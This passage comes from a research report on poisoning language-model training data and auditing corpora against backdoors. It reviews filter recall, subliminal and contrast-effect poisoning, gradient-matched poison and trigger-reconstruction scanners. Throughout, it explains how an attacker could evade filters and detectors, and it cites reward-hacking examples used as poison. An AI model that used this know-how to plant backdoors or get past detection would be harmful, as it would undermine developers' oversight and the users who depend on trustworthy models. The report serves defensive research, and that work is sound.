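Planted web comments give a similar result. In a simulation for *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters used for the Dolma 3 corpus, compared with 7.2% of the pages with their original comments. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. After also accounting for pages without comment sections and comments lost in text extraction, the researchers estimated that 0.13% of attempts on randomly chosen pages would succeed. At that rate,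 250 successes would take about 190,000 attempts, though an attacker who skipped pages without comment sections would need far fewer.

Results for filters designed to detect poison vary much more, and most come from fine-tuning data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two filters on a published backdoor dataset whose poisoned samples share an invented word. One compared word frequencies with those in a reference dataset, and the other asked a language model to judge each sample. Both caught all of the poison, with false-alarm rates of 0% and 6%. The same kinds of filter caught less than 6% of poison that had no visible sign.

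Filters that remove high-perplexity text should work well against gibberish, but the four public pipelines don't use them. The filters are much less useful against fluent poison. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a threshold that caught 15% of the poisoned samples also flagged 18% of the clean ones. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that a perplexity filter with false alarms capped at 5% caught 2.8% of one set of poisoned examples and none of two others, whereas flagging 5% of examples at random would have caught about 5% of the poisoned ones.

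The filter flagged examples that were hard to predict, but the poisoned examples in that study were easier to predict than clean ones. A second filter, based on the loss of a model already trained on the poison, ranked the examples almost perfectly backwards, so reversing it would have separated poisoned from clean almost completely. But a pretraining developer would first have to train a model on the suspect corpus, and an attacker who expected the reversed test could write less predictable poison.

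Other methods do no better on some attacks. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes tests of three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on poisoned contributions. Many of the set-ups caught nothing, and the best caught 40%. At that rate, 150 of 250 poisoned documents would go undetected.

The best published average comes from *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for datasets that combine images and text. Across 19 attack set-ups, it caught 98.4% of the poison on average and never less than 90%. If a text filter did as well, an attacker would have to plant over 6,000 documents for 100 to survive at the average rate, but only 1,000 at the 90% rate. The false-alarm rate was 5.4%, which would mean discarding 810 million clean documents out of 15 billion. A developer might accept that loss, but there would be too many discarded documents for people to review.

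Average recall is also a poor guide to security, because documents made the same way tend to pass or fail together, and the attacker chooses how to make them. The pipelines are public, so the attacker can test drafts on them before publishing. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues varied only the formatting of some machine-generated nonsense pages, the share that survived FineWeb's pipeline ranged from 0% to 91.9%.

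### Searching for what the documents share

If a backdoor takes more than 100 documents, the attacker's main constraint is that those documents have to repeat something, such as the trigger. Reading documents one at a time ignores this constraint, but a computer can look for repetition across the whole corpus without judging any single page.

An auditor could list the strings that occur in between 100 and 10,000 documents. In 15 trillion tokens that list would be enormous, and would include product codes, licence clauses and the names of obscure people. To narrow it, the auditor could check whether the text after a string is consistently unlike the text before it, as it is with the gibberish trigger. There would still be false alarms. For example, the characters that introduce an image embedded in a web page come before long stretches of apparent nonsense in many harmless documents.

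Simple duplicate removal is a weak version of this search. It works against attackers who reuse whole pages. One blogger's crawler trap, for example, appeared 179 times in Common Crawl, a public web archive, but with only 55 distinct texts. Duplicate removal would miss Poison Fountain's pages, because it writes a new response to every request, and all 14 of its archived pages were different.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* argues that its natural trigger leaves little for such searches to find, because the file paths look ordinary and the documents state the rule in normal prose. But the planted command always fetched a script from the same web address, so the documents that taught the command had to repeat that address. An auditor could list every address that the corpus pairs with a download-and-run command. That list would be far shorter than a list of all rare strings.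 Many legitimate programs are installed this way, so somebody would still have to check the addresses, but that is much easier than judging whether a paragraph was written in good faith.

An attacker could spread the documents across many addresses or triggers, leaving fewer for each. If the threshold applies to each one separately, the attacker needs more documents in total. The search fails when the documents share only a meaning or a style, and the auditor then has to read them instead.

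### Provenance and smaller corpora

Provenance rules screen documents by their source. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggests giving less weight to pages that anyone can post on, filtering comments separately from the main text, and comparing successive copies of a page to flag new additions. The paper found comments on only 3.4% of pages, so dropping them all would probably lose little, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who owns the website.

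Some evidence suggests that provenance can help where reading the content fails, though it comes from the stored memories of AI agents and not from training data. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a screen that caught 83% of hidden instructions refused none of 360 fabricated memories. The poisoned memory kept 35% of its usefulness without a defence. It kept 56% when the system ranked entries partly by how much it trusted their source, so much of the damage remained.

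A list of known bad sources is less promising. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers watch online communities, where people often say which tools they use against crawlers. Yet 88.5% of the distinct tool-generated documents they found in Common Crawl came from two sites that no post in their data mentioned. An attacker trying to stay hidden would be even less likely to post about what they were doing.

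Training on a smaller random sample of a corpus reduces the number of poisoned documents, a benefit that the old focus on percentages would have hidden. Suppose 250 of 15 billion documents are poisoned, and the developer trains on a random 260 million of them. On average, about four poisoned documents remain. For 100 to remain, the attacker would need to plant about 5,800 in the full corpus. Sampling works even against poison that no filter can recognise, as long as the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents. It doesn't help against false claims whose effect depends on their share of the text about a subject, because that share stays the same.

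The drawback is that the model would be trained on only about one fifty-eighth of the text. Training on the smaller corpus several times would recover some of the lost performance, but it would also repeat each surviving poisoned document. The 72-model experiment didn't test whether four poisoned documents repeated 60 times each would have a similar effect to 250 different ones.

A developer could instead choose a small corpus by source. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, and the same share of 15 billion documents would be about 10 million. One person would need seven or eight years to read 3% of those, but a small team could do it in a year. Unlike choosing documents at random, choosing them by source reduces the number of poisoned documents only if the attacker has stayed out of the chosen sources. An attacker who knows which sources were chosen can concentrate on them,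 as in the snapshot attack on Wikipedia.

### Auditing a corpus for Scientist AI

Curating a corpus can mean selecting which documents to include or labelling the ones already there. Bengio and colleagues mainly propose labelling, in the form of contextualization. Since Bengio expects to use the same raw data as current models, the corpus would be no smaller, and an auditor who read documents from it at random would face the same 3%.

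The labels could still save a lot of work. An auditor with good reason to trust the sources of 95% of the records could search only the other 5%. Reading 3% of those would mean reading 22.5 million records, compared with 450 million for 3% of the full 15 billion. This works only if the trust is justified, because nobody would check the other 95%.

With source labels, an auditor can also compare records from the same author or site and find which sources first used an unusual phrase. Sampling whole sources at random would work less well. If all the poison came from five websites, the auditor would have to examine 45% of all websites for a 95% chance of including at least one of the five. If the attacker used 250 websites, examining 1.2% would be enough, but each of the 250 would contain only one poisoned page and might look harmless. The attacker writes some of the labels, such as the author's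 name and the date on the page, but the date when a crawler first saw the page is harder to fake.

Rewriting the text might remove some poison before the audit begins. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested this by having a language model rewrite poisoned documents as synthetic training data. The rewriting removed the signal from the gibberish attack and another attack that used unnatural strings, but kept about two thirds of the planted claims. Contextualization may remove less, because it has to preserve what people claimed and may quote their exact words, including a trigger.

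The records that the pipeline treats as observations should be the easiest to audit. If one in a thousand records were an observation (an invented figure), there would be 15 million of them. A limit of 100 would be far too loose, since a single forged observation can make the ideal posterior certain of a falsehood. To have a 95% chance of catching one forgery, the auditor would have to check 14.25 million records, so it would make sense to check them all. Measurements would take the most work, because the auditor would have to confirm each one with whoever made it. Those that couldn't be confirmed could go into the corpus as claims instead.

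## Poison that cannot be seen in any single document

The audit calculations assumed that a careful enough reader could recognise a poisoned document. Several experiments have now produced poison that gives such a reader few signs to detect. One taught models a response that appeared nowhere in their training data. In others, the poison did almost nothing until the researchers added clean data, or it consisted of harmless facts or lists of numbers. Most of this work concerns fine-tuning, and it isn't clear how much of it an attacker could repeat by publishing web pages for a pretraining crawl to collect.

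### A response missing from the training data

The main pretraining evidence comes from *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025). They trained models from scratch that learned to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although the secret never appeared in the training text. They intended the method for publishers, who could poison their own data this way and later check whether a company had trained on it.

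Every training document pushes a model's parameters in some direction. The researchers used their own model to calculate the direction in which the secret would push the parameters, then searched for other text that pushes them in nearly the same direction. Training on this substitute text has some of the effect of training on the secret.

The method worked in models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 5 or 10 billion tokens. In one test of the 360-million-parameter model, poison made up 0.003% of the training text, or about 150,000 tokens. These were split into 290 sequences of 512 tokens, some of them duplicates. The closeness of 290 to the 250 documents is probably a coincidence. The researchers didn't hold the amount of poison fixed while the corpus grew, so they provide no evidence on whether the required number of poisoned documents stays constant.

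The researchers checked whether each token of the secret response was among the 20 that the model considered most likely. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so a random token would be among those 20 about once in 2,500 tries, and five in a row would be about once in 10¹⁷. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model and four responses of five tokens each, the probability of an equally good match by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. This leaves no real doubt that the model had trained on the poison. It is weaker evidence that the model would produce the secret response, because a token can be among the 20 most likely and still be improbable. However, the researchers also published samples in which a model did produce it.

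A reader would have noticed this poison because it was mostly word salad, but could not have told what a model would learn from it. A standard quality classifier rated every poisoned sequence as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues say that a perplexity filter would catch the poison too, but they give an average perplexity of 8.6, which would be normal for ordinary prose. That figure is probably a log loss, in which case the perplexity is about 5,400. An attacker would also need to know the target's tokenizer and architecture, and to train a model before writing any poison.

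So this version of the attack would probably fail against a developer who filters for quality. But it weakens the case for searching a corpus for repeated strings, because that case assumed that poisoned documents must contain the trigger or the planted response. The published example of the poison does share several unusual words with the secret prompt, so a search might still find something.

### Clean data that brings out the poison

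*Homeopathic Learning* reports fine-tuning experiments in which poison that was harmless alone created a backdoor once the researchers added clean data. They instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users with one particular first name. The lists contained no German. An ordinary Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German.

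The researchers then added 100,000 lists that an ordinary copy of the model had written for users with other names or no name. The new model answered in German 72% of the time when a user gave the chosen name, and never otherwise. Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because the same number of training steps on the poison alone produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German at most 4% of the time.

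Similar experiments with misaligned behaviour used examples of reward hacking, in which a model meets the stated grading criterion without properly doing the task. Each example came with an instruction that told the model to aim only at passing the grader. Developers use such instructions, called inoculation prompts, so that the model associates the bad behaviour with the instruction and behaves well without it.

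When all 970 training examples were poisoned, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When only 194 (20%) were poisoned and the rest were the model's own clean answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7%. Under an ordinary assistant prompt, it was only 4.5%. These are peak rates during training, averaged over three runs and scored by another language model, so the figures are uncertain.

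The clean data had to resemble the poison to have much effect. The misalignment rate was 9.7% with general instructions as the clean data. With mathematical word problems it was 6.0%, no higher than with poison alone. A small image classifier showed the same pattern. Adding correctly labelled digits from the poisoned classes raised its rate of triggered errors on other digits from 9.8% to 60.5%, while adding as many digits from other classes lowered it slightly.

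### A regression model of the contrast effect

We can explain how clean data could do this with a simple regression model. Suppose the model predicts how strongly an answer shows the trait, such as speaking German, by adding two weights. It adds u if the prompt contains the training task (here, continuing a list of numbers) and v if it contains the trigger.

The n_p poisoned examples contain both the task and the trigger and come from a source with the full trait, so they pull u + v towards 1. The n_c clean examples contain only the task and come from a source without the trait, so they pull u towards 0. Fine-tuning also starts from a model without the trait, which acts as a penalty on both weights. The best weights minimise

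n_p(1 − u − v)² + n_c u² + a u² + c v²,

where a and c are the strengths of the two penalties. Setting both derivatives to zero gives n_p(1 − u − v) = (a + n_c)u = cv, and solving for v gives

v = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)).

An ordinary question from a user with the chosen name contains the trigger but not the number task, so v is the fraction of the trait that appears in the answer. The researchers assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task takes up most of the prompt and the trigger is only a name. A model trained on poison alone therefore finds it easier to attach the trait to the task, where it has no effect on ordinary conversation. Adding clean examples, which contain the task without the trait, makes the model attach the trait to the trigger instead.

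The table uses the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500. For unrelated clean data, the researchers drop n_c from the formula.

| Training data | No clean examples | 1,000 clean | 10,000 clean | 100,000 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned, similar clean data | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 500 poisoned, similar clean data | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 5,000 poisoned, unrelated clean data | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

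The researchers offer the model as a hypothesis. It doesn't explain why another language model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

In this model, the earlier picture of clean data as neutral holds when there is plenty of similar clean data. As that data increases, v approaches n_p/(n_p + c), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This has the same form as the counting model's estimate for a trigger that clean text never contains. A pretraining corpus probably has more than enough ordinary text to bring v close to this limit, so adding more should make little difference, as Souly and colleagues found. A narrow fine-tuning dataset may be far from the limit, and then clean examples of the right kind can help the attacker a great deal.

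That explanation for pretraining is an inference, because *Homeopathic Learning* includes no pretraining experiments on language models. Some evidence also points against it. Adding clean data weakened the German backdoor once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example, and poison in a large pretraining run is usually far sparser than that.

### Harmless facts

Some poisoned datasets contain only items that are harmless on their own. *Homeopathic Learning* describes an earlier experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with obsolete names from an 1838 book. The model took on a nineteenth-century persona in conversations unrelated to birds. The effect was much weaker in open models.

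The later researchers tied the old names to a trigger and added current bird names as clean data. Qwen3-8B showed the persona in 8.1% of triggered responses when trained on 600 poisoned examples alone, and in 71.9% when trained on those plus 20,000 clean examples. The researchers found that the model scoring the responses was too lenient, but the increase is too large for leniency alone to explain.

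An auditor who read all 600 of these examples together could notice that every bird name was obsolete, but a single example would show only an old name for a bird. Even an auditor who noticed the pattern would need some imagination to predict that a model would generalise from birds to a whole historical period.

Once a persona exists, its spread seems fairly regular. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often fine-tuned personas appear inside and outside the subject of their training data. Across five models, the two rates fell close to a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts each percentage into a position on a bell curve. An auditor could use such a line to estimate how far a known persona spreads, but would first have to think to look for it.

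### Traits in unrelated text

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes poison that a reader would not have found even by reading the whole dataset. The researchers gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the lists also developed a stronger preference for owls. Misalignment spread in the same way, including through reasoning about mathematics problems that the researchers had filtered for correct, well-behaved answers. Language models prompted to look for the traits in the data couldn't find them reliably, and the researchers found no sign of them when they checked by hand.

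The effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models, except for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably started from the same checkpoint. The patterns in the numbers apparently affect only closely related models. Cloud and colleagues proved that if teacher and student start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student towards the teacher.

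Later work found that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied how it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters. The effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student model gave wolves as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% of the time without a system prompt.

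The title is slightly overstated. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Gemma-3-4b-it did pick up the German trait when the researchers trained all its parameters, but in most runs the trait disappeared later in training. Both results still suggest this is an unreliable way to attack a model.

Subliminal poisoning of pretraining looks especially unlikely. A model pretrained from scratch starts from random parameters that an outsider can't copy, so the outsider couldn't build a related teacher model to generate numbers for a web page. Developers who train on the output of their own models are more exposed, and so is LawZero's plan to fine-tune an open model into an early guardrail. If a copy of that open model also rewrote the training records, it might pass on its traits through records that looked accurate.

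Whether clean data helps against this kind of poison seems to depend on whether there is a trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* cites an earlier study of subliminal learning without triggers, in which taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated the trait. In the German experiment, where only the poisoned prompts contained the chosen name, the backdoor formed even with a much larger share of clean data.

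### Judging documents by their joint effect

An auditor who can't judge documents one at a time has to judge how a set of them affects a model. Training a small model on a suspicious source and examining the result can miss the poison. In the German experiment, the model trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists behaved normally, so an auditor using this test would have accepted them.

Training on the whole corpus with and without the source would be better, because the clean data would then supply any contrast the poison depends on. Testing each of 1,000 sources this way takes 1,000 extra training runs. The method also fails if an attacker places 250 documents in each of two sources, because removing either source leaves enough poison in the other. Testing every pair of sources would take about 500,000 runs.

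Influence functions are an alternative that takes less compute. They estimate how a trained model would change if one training example had counted for slightly more or less, without retraining the model. *Detecting Instruction Fine-tuning Attack on Language Models with Influence Function* (Li, 2025) uses them to look for poisoned fine-tuning examples. This is the right approach for poison that isn't visible in any single document, because it looks for effects on the trained model instead of suspicious wording. However, each score reflects a small change to one example with everything else held fixed, so the scores may miss examples that are harmful only as a group. An auditor also has to choose which behaviour to measure.

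Whichever comparison the auditor uses, a backdoor will stay hidden unless the auditor finds the trigger or some trace of it inside the model.

### Reconstructing triggers

The most practical results so far come from Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Their scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on the tendency of fine-tuned models to memorise poisoned examples, and works in three main steps:

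1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and samples 510 continuations with different settings. Poisoned models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It collects fragments that recur in these samples.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays unusually little attention to a trigger, the model's next words become more predictable, and its answers differ from its normal ones.

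The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed phrase and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The poisoned models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

All of the backdoors came from fine-tuning, and the scanner would probably do worse against poisoned pretraining. A fine-tuned model has seen its poison recently, in a small dataset and a known format, whereas a pretrained model has seen 250 poisoned pages once each among billions. The auditor also wouldn't know how to make the pretrained model recall those pages. Even a fine-tuned model can fail to memorise its poison. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on one of their backdoored models and found only weak evidence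 that the model had memorised the poison.

The researchers instead trained a reference model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The reference model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its response to the trigger, so prompts on which the two still differ may be close to the trigger. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts this way and scored the rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect. For a backdoor triggered by excessive enthusiasm for a series of novels, their better measure scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor triggered by a fixed string, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

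The method works best when ordinary prompts resemble the trigger, but few would resemble a meaningless string. The researchers also deliberately included some groups related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain them. An attacker could not hide the difference in activity without weakening the backdoor. However, an attacker who poisons pretraining has another advantage, because the reference model might have trained on the same web pages.

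### Reading a trigger from the weights

An auditor may be able to find a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned one and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless because two unrelated clean fine-tuned models give similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in a few clean fine-tuned models. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

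Khilar also found ways to defeat the method. An attacker who knew the formula could keep the trigger's score low by adding a penalty to the training objective, and the backdoor still worked perfectly. But someone who only publishes web pages can't change that objective. In reviewing the theory, Khilar similarly notes that proofs that backdoors can be undetectable assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly, while Kaneko gives reason to think that any backdoor a model can learn from data can also be reconstructed from its weights.

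In principle, this method could help against data poisoning, but it needs a clean original for comparison, and a model poisoned in pretraining has none. An early checkpoint would be a poor substitute, because the difference would include everything the model had learned since.

Research on the internals of models poisoned in pretraining has mostly started from known triggers. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters whose triggers switch the output language. They identified the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most involved in the trigger and the ten most involved in choosing a language normally. The overlap they report works out to three to six shared heads. So the backdoor had largely reused existing components, and an auditor can't count on finding a separate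 one for it.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a similar language-switching backdoor in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The models' internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the response. The researchers already knew the trigger, so although they found a trace of the backdoor, their results don't show that an auditor without that knowledge could have found it.

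### Checks on a predictor that outputs probabilities

A Scientist AI used as a guardrail would be easier to test than a chatbot in one respect, because auditors know that its most dangerous failure would be underestimating harm. They usually don't know what a backdoor would make a chatbot do. To test the guardrail, an auditor could take 1,000 actions known to be dangerous, add each token in the vocabulary to every one, and look for tokens that consistently lower the estimated harm.

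With 100,000 tokens and 500-token queries, the predictor would process 50 billion tokens, which would take about 0.1% of the computation needed to train it on 15 trillion. Testing every pair of tokens would take 100,000 times as much computation, or about 110 times the amount used in training. Longer triggers are impractical to test for unless part of a trigger has some effect on its own.

A single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in Bullwinkel and colleagues' smallest models, but their other models were less sensitive to partial triggers, as were those of Souly and colleagues. A guided search would be faster than trying every string, but Khilar cites a competition in which such searches recovered only about 16% of triggers, roughly what random guessing achieved. A person would also have to review the results, because some words should lower the estimate,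 such as those revealing that an action takes place in a simulation.

To stop triggers from forming, *Homeopathic Learning* suggests removing or standardising features that identify the source of each training example. But a Scientist AI depends on such features to judge its sources. The source labels used in contextualization could therefore supply the contrast that turns weak poison into a backdoor. The backdoor might stay inactive when a query lacks the label, but an attacker could try to activate it by quoting the source in a request to the guardrail.

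Developers could also defend against a backdoor without finding its trigger in advance. Suppose they divide the corpus at random into five parts and train a separate predictor on each. Each part would contain about 50 of an attacker's 250 documents, and if the threshold of 100 from the gibberish experiments applied, none of the five predictors would learn the backdoor. With 500 documents, the average per part would reach 100. If only one or two predictors learned the backdoor, the others would still give a high estimate of harm when the attacker used the trigger, and the guardrail could block any action on which the predictors disagreed.

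Nobody appears to have tested this on a scientist-style predictor. As with training on any smaller random sample, each predictor gets less text, and the method doesn't protect against false claims that need no trigger. If one backdoored language model had contextualized the whole corpus, all five predictors might agree on the same mistake.
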